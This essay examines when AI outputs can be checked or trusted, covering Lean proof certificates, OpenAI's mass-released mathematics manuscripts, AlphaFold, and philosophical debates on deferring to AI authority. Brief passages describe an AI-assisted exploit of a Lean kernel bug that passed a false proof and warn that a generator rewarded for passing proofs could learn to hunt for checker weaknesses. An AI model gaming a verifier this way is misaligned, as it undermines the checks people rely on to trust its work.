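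A proof that passes Lean's checker can still be misleading. Its author can add an assumption as an axiom, or fill a gap with a placeholder called "sorry". Lean can list both, but someone has to check the list. The formal statement can also differ from what the mathematician meant. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like the one in her textbook but has a different meaning.

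### What a passed proof is worth

Suppose only 10% of a language model's proofs are correct, and a checker passes every correct proof and one wrong proof in 10,000. Out of 100,000 proofs, all 10,000 correct ones pass, along with nine of the 90,000 wrong ones. A proof that passes is therefore correct with probability 10,000 / 10,009, or about 99.9%, even though most of the model's proofs are wrong.

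The quality of the generator makes little difference until it is almost always wrong:

| Share of the generator's proofs that are right | Right proofs passed (of 100,000) | Wrong proofs passed | Chance that a passed proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | about 91% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | about 50% |

Suppose 2% of the formal statements don't express the intended theorem. The chance that a passed proof establishes that theorem then falls to about 0.98 × 0.999, or 98%. A better kernel couldn't raise it above 98%, because the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

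Even 98% may be too high, since a faulty statement can be easier to prove than the correct version. For instance, if its conditions contradict each other, anything follows from them. Suppose the model proves 10% of the correct statements but 50% of the faulty ones. Out of 10,000 statements, it proves 980 of the 9,800 correct ones and 100 of the 200 faulty ones, so about 91% of the passed proofs (980 of 1,080) establish the right thing.

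The rate of one wrong proof in 10,000 is invented. The real rate for ordinary slips is probably far lower, but that may not hold when someone deliberately searches for weaknesses. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the Lean developers as saying that he produced it with AI assistance and that it exploited a bug in the kernel. They released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug.

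Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that an independent checker, Nanoda, had missed the error too. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit a bug in each checker. Two checkers protect well against accidents, because a random mistake is unlikely to hit a weak spot in both. They protect less well against a generator rewarded for getting proofs passed, since it could learn to look for such spots.

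### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Proofs in ordinary language have no kernel to catch mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish in this challenge without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several purported solutions that had looked credible at first, and that proper vetting would take days.

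On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced formal versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and about a third according to Quanta Magazine. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

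Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the release, but that figure reflects only the errors found in the first days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

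Expert reading is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in number theory and Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Asking another AI model is no substitute, because its verdict, even if correct, comes from the same kind of source as the proof. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol and got the reply that one high-profile result was "a serious hallucination".

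*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results for roughly 9% of them. That is close to the 10% in the calculation, but it isn't the same quantity, and outsiders don't know how many of the other attempts ended in a convincing wrong proof. That number matters little for results with a Lean proof, but for the rest it would help readers judge how often a plausible manuscript from this model is wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

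Leech and colleagues also noted that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion always behave well, shows how a formal version can differ from the original. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the written proof with its Lean version and found that the Lean version often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change. The Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

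Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led that comparison, still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem but not the paper's explanation of it.

In a case from computer science, by contrast, the answer is credible but the argument is hard to follow. One of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently find even good approximate answers to many problems unless they can also solve some notoriously hard problems exactly. Because the proof has a Lean certificate, Aaronson (2026) is "pretty sure" in *The Mathocalypse* that it works, although apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the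 conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. They believe the result for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the written argument.

People can't check a certificate they can't see. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It said that the Lean version was complete, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) argues that the announcement doesn't make clear what the model is supposed to have proved. Until outsiders can read the formal statement, they can only take OpenAI's word for the result.

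Formal checking also catches people's mistakes. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. The work is also getting faster. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. But a paper from Meta in May, which claimed to formalise 26 textbooks, was full of errors, so claims of formalisation also need checking.

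### Checks outside mathematics

Computer programs are the nearest thing to proofs, because anyone can run them. But programmers usually test a program on a few chosen inputs, which only measures its success rate on those inputs. A sorting program could pass ten tests by storing the ten correct answers. Checking each answer as it arrives is better. A list is correctly sorted if no item is smaller than the one before it and the items are the same as in the original. This check is simpler than most sorting programs, and it works however bad the program is.

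Few programming tasks have such a complete check, since nobody can define exactly what, for example, a good booking website should do. Even tests can reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. Programmers can also prove in Lean that a program does what they specified. One tester who attacked such a program found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in behaviour that nobody had specified, and the other was in the runtime, the code needed to run Lean programs.

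AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, makes predictions that laboratories can check. In a regular competition called CASP, entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 did far better than its rivals, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. But CASP tested the system, as the 1,000 photographs tested the skin model. DeepMind and its partners have since released over 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand for every structure that laboratories have measured. For most of these proteins, laboratories could check the prediction but have not done so.

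A biologist can still do a partial check that takes less work. If the predicted structure places an amino acid where a drug attaches, she can change that amino acid and see whether the drug still attaches. A result that fits the prediction supports it more strongly the less likely that result would be if the prediction were wrong. Otherwise, she relies on AlphaFold's record with similar proteins and on the confidence score it gives for each part of the structure.

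For the skin model, the full check is a biopsy, which the doctor hoped to avoid. If she ordered one for every mole, she would not need the model. She can check the argument for a drug dose beforehand, but she will learn whether the dose suits this patient only after he has taken it.

Legal work is often in between, since a lawyer can check a memo by reading the cases it cites. Suppose she needs three hours to write a memo and two hours to properly check one from a language model. If the model's memo is wrong, she writes her own from scratch. When the model is right 60% of the time, using it takes her 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 hours on average, longer than writing the memo herself. In general, if checking takes *c* hours and writing takes *w* hours, the model saves her time only if it is right more often than *c*/*w*, here two thirds of the time. In Lean, *c* is close to zero once somebody has confirmed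 the formal statement, so even a model that usually fails is worth using.

Some advice cannot be checked, however much effort the user spends. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers will see how one choice turns out but not the other. A good outcome is weak evidence that the advice was good, and it comes only after she has acted.

### Trusting the checker

Reliabilists can explain why an unreliable model's proof deserves belief. The belief comes from accepting what the kernel passes, which can be reliable even though accepting what the model writes isn't. The generality problem is milder here because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so its record in algebra is good evidence of its reliability in computer science. The record of translating statements carries over less easily, since some subjects have many more definitions to get wrong.

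The kernel also helps with Durán and Formanek's problem of where a chain of checks ends. Nobody could survey the 13 million lines of code in Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, but specialists can read the much shorter program that checks them. They still have to trust the computer it runs on, and the July bug shows that they can miss errors in the program. Even so, the chain ends much closer to something people understand than it does with the skin model.

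Internalists can accept this kind of justification. A mathematician who accepts the Unique Games proof because of its certificate may not know why the conjecture is true, but she can give an argument that it is. She knows that the kernel applies rules she accepts, that the proof adds no axioms, and that competent people have compared the formal statement with the conjecture. If nobody has made that comparison, her argument has a gap. A reader who sees only the word "verified" beside the result has no such argument and is in much the same position as the doctor who reads "benign".

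In the public benchmark that Lean runs for AI systems, people review each new problem before adding it, and software checks the solutions. Reviewing these problems is manageable because they need perhaps a page of new definitions at most.

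## When to let an AI system's judgement replace one's own

A mathematician can rely on a Lean certificate as a check, but a doctor can't check a model's "benign" classification without a biopsy. So far, the doctor has had no firm view of her own about the mole. Suppose instead that its border looks irregular to her and she thinks it is malignant, but the model classifies it as benign. If she gives up her diagnosis because the model's is different, without working out where she went wrong, she is deferring to it. A good success rate isn't enough to justify this, because the model's rate has to be compared with her own. She also has to decide what to do with the reasons she already had for her diagnosis.

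### Authority over actions and beliefs

The main idea in the philosophical debate about deference comes from political philosophy. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate for someone if she acts better on the reasons she already has by following its orders than by working out for herself what those reasons require. If a climber wants to get home alive and her guide judges snow better than she does, she should turn back when he tells her to, even if the slope looks safe to her. His authority comes from her own reasons, so it doesn't extend to telling her which mountains are worth climbing.

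Linda Zagzebski applied this thesis to belief, and Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, sets out her two versions of it. On the first, a person should treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that believing what the authority believes is more likely to give her the truth than working it out herself. On the second, she should do so if a belief formed that way is more likely to survive her own careful reflection.

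Zagzebski concluded that an authority's belief should preempt a person's own reasons on a question, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. Her main argument, which she took from Raz, is that a person who always follows a better judge makes as few mistakes as the judge, and she would make more if she mixed in her own opinion.

Jäger divides preemption into two requirements, that the person adopt the authority's belief and that she let it replace her own reasons. The track-record argument supports the first much better than the second.

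### What it costs to overrule a better judge

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a person is right 80% of the time and an AI system 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, we should expect this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 19 | 1 |

Suppose a person answers 76 of 100 questions correctly on her own, an AI system answers 95 correctly, and they disagree on 23. If she always follows the system, she gets 95 right. If she overrules it on a random half of the disagreements, she can expect to get 85.5 right, halfway between her own score and the system's. When they disagree, the system is right 19 times in 23, or about 83%. That is lower than its overall 95%, so a disagreement should make her a little less confident in the system's answer, but she should still accept it.

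Her errors and the system's may not be independent, since people and systems often find the same cases hard. But if she knows only the two success rates, she has no reason to overrule the system, however the errors are related. The system gets 15 more questions right than she does, and this difference has to come from questions on which they disagree. So if they disagree on *d* questions, the system is right on (*d* + 15)/2 of them. If she also makes every mistake the system makes, they disagree on 15 questions and the system is right on all of them. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 25 and the system is right on 20, or 80%.

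The size of the difference in reliability matters a lot. Jäger remarks that we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. If their errors were independent, the better judge would be right in only 53% of their disagreements. Almost any sign that he was performing below his usual level would be enough reason to overrule him.

The doctor may also know that the system does badly on the kind of case she is judging. The skin model was right on 98% of common moles and 68% of rare ones. If the doctor is right 80% of the time on both, the model is right in only about 35% of their disagreements about rare moles, so she should trust her own judgement on those. She would be right 96.2% of the time if she followed the model on common moles and her own judgement on rare ones, compared with 95% if she always followed the model.

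This small gain depends on recognising rare moles. If she mistakes one common mole in ten for a rare one, her success rate falls to 94.6%, and she would have done better never to overrule the model. The gain also disappears if she is right on only 60% of rare moles, because the model is then still right in most of their disagreements. To gain from overruling a system on some kind of case, a person has to be better than the system on that kind, as well as know that the system is weak there.

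### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Defenders of the total evidence view, including Jennifer Lackey and Jäger, hold that a person should give an authority's judgement great weight but consider it together with her own reasons. In the example, this leads to the same answers as preemption, but with different confidence. Someone who has replaced her own reasons with the system's judgement should be 95% confident in its answer whether or not she had agreed with it. On the total evidence view, she should be about 99% confident when they agree (76 out of 77) and 83% confident when they don't.

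The total evidence view seems right about this. Jäger reports a similar argument from Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's belief and an independent reason together support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. Keeping one's own view also has a practical use. If the person sends the 23 disagreements to a specialist who is always right, the specialist corrects four of the system's five errors and the success rate rises to 99%. If she has set her own view aside, she doesn't know which 23 questions to send.

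Preemptionists reply that the authority has probably considered her reasons already, so she would count them twice if she also weighed them herself. Jäger doubts that anyone can make this objection precise, but the example suggests a way. If she makes every mistake the system makes, they agree on 85 questions and are right on 80 of them, or 94%. Their agreement then gives her no extra support. Double counting is a danger when two judges rely on the same evidence in the same way, but it is a reason to give her own view less weight rather than to ignore it.

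An authority may also have missed something. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor knew the route by heart, but the story doesn't show that he had considered the trainee's calculations.

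Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption by limiting it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and a layperson sees no comet in a clear sky, she needn't defer to him, because her own observation is as good a method as his and the question is no longer in his domain. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose his authority even if she looked up and saw the comet. The limit is still useful, because it explains why a doctor who can see that the "mole" in a photograph is a speck of ink should not defer to a model that classifies it as malignant.

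The remaining dispute is about what it means to replace a reason. Zagzebski says that replacing a reason doesn't mean ignoring it. Jäger and Dormandy suggest that it means no longer basing one's belief on that reason, which seems to be a loss if the reason was good. Arnon Keren defends preemption by arguing that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, which someone who still weighs her own reasons has not done. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, but allows that preemption may sometimes be appropriate, for example when a person has no idea about the question and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

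Lackey thinks that preemption, letting an authority's judgement replace one's own, is never justified. She argues that someone raised among extremists would choose extremists as authorities and then have no reasons left with which to correct them. Jäger replies that extremists aren't authorities if an authority must in fact be a better judge, but he admits that this doesn't help anyone who has chosen the wrong authorities. Lackey also worries about "predatory experts", who abuse the trust people place in them. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* nevertheless partially defends preemption, allowing rational disagreement with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

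### Lange's account of deference to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines. It adopts Jäger's definition of a recognised authority, which must be in a substantially better position than the user to achieve a particular goal, such as gaining true beliefs, in a particular domain. Because of this advantage, it must be able and prepared to help the user reach that goal. The user must also correctly believe all this. Lange thinks that some AI systems may qualify, since an authority needs superior reliability but does not need to have beliefs or intend to communicate.

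Lange rejects preemption for such systems because he thinks its usual problems get worse. A user who knows how often a system is right may assume that it has already taken her reasons into account. Lange also thinks AI systems lack the signs of unreliability that people show, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves. This is too strong, because a calibrated confidence score works much like hesitation. Finally, a patient who defers to a human doctor can often ask for his reasons, but a doctor who defers to a system that outputs only "benign" gets no reasons to replace her own.

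On Lange's alternative, a user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of four situations:

- *Domain mismatch*: the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- *Undermined reliability*: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- *Conflicting authority*: a comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- *Novel evidence*: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

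These are defeaters, and Lange divides them into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the answer itself, while an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the source. If the doctor learns that the camera is faulty, the model's answer loses its value and she has to rely on her own examination. If she learns something new about the patient, the model's answer is still good evidence, and she has to weigh it against the new information.

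Suppose the patient mentions that the mole has changed shape in the past month. The doctor knows the model didn't use this information, because its only input is one photograph. This is easier to establish than it would be with a colleague, even though the model is opaque, because she only needs to know its input, not how it reached its answer. Say half of patients with a malignant mole report such a change, compared with one in 20 of those with a benign one. In the clinic where "benign" answers are wrong once in 940, the patient's report raises the chance of cancer to about 1 in 95. That is just above the limit of 1 in 100, so she should order the biopsy. She can do so without rejecting the model's answer, since the mole is still about 99% likely to be harmless.

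Lange's general definition, on which an output is a "contributory reason", fits this case well, but his procedure fits less well because it offers only deferring and withholding. A user who defers unless one of four exceptions applies behaves much like a preemptionist who accepts some limits. A user who weighs reasons doesn't need a separate list of exceptions, though a busy doctor may find the list easier to use.

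The condition about conflicting authorities also shows why a user shouldn't discard her own view. Suppose two systems, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, give opposite answers. Each is then equally likely to be right, so a user without an opinion might as well choose at random. If she has an independent opinion that is right 80% of the time, the system that agrees with her has an 80% chance of being right.

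Lange concludes that few current systems meet his standard. The closest are narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

Rico Hauswald argued for artificial epistemic authorities in a 2025 article that Lange draws on. On his functional view, something is an authority because it is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. The older view, which Lange attributes to Goldman, requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (2026), under a title questioning why there shouldn't be reliable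 "bullshit machines". *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, argues that revising concepts like authority to suit AI does little to answer the important questions.

Hauswald seems to be right about the doctor's decision. The calculations use success rates and the relation between errors, so they give the same result whether or not the system has beliefs. Mizrahi's point matters more afterwards, when a patient wants someone to answer for a mistake.

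Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that a system's accuracy alone doesn't oblige people to rely on it. They hold that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. According to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, AI can hold only a weak authority, in certain contexts. But Ferrario and colleagues argue that a person who successfully makes a system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. In that case, a patient should defer to the doctor and her model together.

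That is attractive, but it assumes that the pair is a better judge than the model alone, and experiments have tested this.

### How people and AI systems do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared.

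| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

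Two of the tasks Vaccaro and colleagues discuss come from the same research and used the same design. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's and they kept any answer they shared with it, they settled about 60% of the disagreements correctly, while following the AI every time would have settled 69% of them correctly. When people identified birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That fits the case of the rare moles, where overruling the model helps only if the doctor recognises them.

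These results varied enormously between experiments, and they are partly out of date because the systems are older than today's language models. If AI systems have since overtaken people on more of these tasks, more of the tasks now belong in the last row of the table, unless people have also become better at deferring. Later experiments with language models had mixed results. Steyvers and colleagues found that when people overruled the model, they were right less often than it was, while Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that links to sources helped people reject wrong answers.

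Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing between fixed options. The average effect was +0.19 on creative tasks and −0.27 on decision tasks. The difference between them was significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not significantly different from zero. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance, as a clinic would by sending every rare mole to a dermatologist. These combinations did slightly better than people or the AI alone, but with only four results the gain could be due to chance.

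### Losing the ability to notice errors

A doctor who always follows the model stops practising her own diagnosis. The loss of skill wouldn't show in her results, because she would still be right 95% of the time by following the model. Lange calls this loss expertise atrophy, and Marchal and colleagues warn of "cognitive deskilling" and of a point at which people no longer review what AI agents produce.

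A person's loss of skill would show when the system changed. Suppose new cameras cut the system's success rate from 95% to 70%. A person who is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would see her disagreements with it rise from 23% of cases to 38%, which she would almost certainly notice. If her own rate had fallen to 60%, disagreements would rise only from 41% to 46%. At 50%, she would disagree with the system half the time however accurate it was, so the disagreements would give her no warning.

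Lange argues that his account reduces this problem, since users have to stay active to notice defeaters. This is only a prediction, and there is some reason to doubt it, because a clinician who defers by default may practise mainly on the exceptions. Writing down her own diagnosis before seeing the system's output would probably help more. A preemptionist can recommend this too, since Zagzebski doesn't ask anyone to ignore their reasons. But it takes time, and saving time was part of the reason for deferring.

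The hospital also needs some diagnoses that doctors make without the model. If every doctor defers to the model, the diagnoses in the hospital's records will be the model's own, and testing the model against those records later would compare it with itself.

### Moral questions and questions of value

People defer to authorities for reasons other than gaining true beliefs. Jäger describes "Socratic" authorities, who may not know the answer themselves but help others understand a question by showing them how their reasons fit together. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong. Preemption hinders this because pupils replace their reasons with the teacher's.

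The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that understanding why something is true matters especially in ethics. In one of her examples, a woman wonders whether eating meat is wrong and accepts the word of a friend she knows to be reliable instead of thinking it through. She may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she couldn't explain it to anyone and wouldn't know what to conclude about fish or leather. Hills holds that people should aim for this understanding because acting well includes acting for the right reasons, and the friend's word isn't one of the reasons that make eating meat wrong.

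The skin model's user also gives up understanding, but her patient loses little, since he wants the right diagnosis. Hills's argument is therefore strongest where understanding is part of the goal. Even in ethics, it doesn't show that people should never defer. Someone about to do serious harm should listen to a wise friend who tells him to stop, even if he understands why only later. But the adviser must be wise, and that is hard to establish for an AI system because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to test it on.

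When an ordinary decision depends on what a person values, a system's track record covers only part of it. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that would help her live longer and one that would leave her more comfortable. The system's record can justify deferring to its estimate of how long she will live under each, but there is no record of how often the system has been right about which one she should choose.

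Some advice mixes an estimate of risk with a judgement about how bad each outcome would be. A doctor's decision about a biopsy, for example, depends on the chance of cancer and on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy. A model that reports the chance of cancer leaves that comparison to the doctor and patient, but one that only prints "order a biopsy" has the comparison built in. They then can't tell whether the advice reflects a high risk of cancer or a low weight on scarring. They have reason to defer to the model about the risk, so they need a system that reports it separately.

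Zagzebski's second thesis concerns whether a belief would survive the person's own reflection. Developers could test this by counting how often people still endorsed a system's advice a year later, but these counts would not supply the missing record, because the system's arguments may have shaped people's later judgements, such as how a patient views the treatment she chose. A system that was very good at persuading people would do well on this measure even if its advice was poor.
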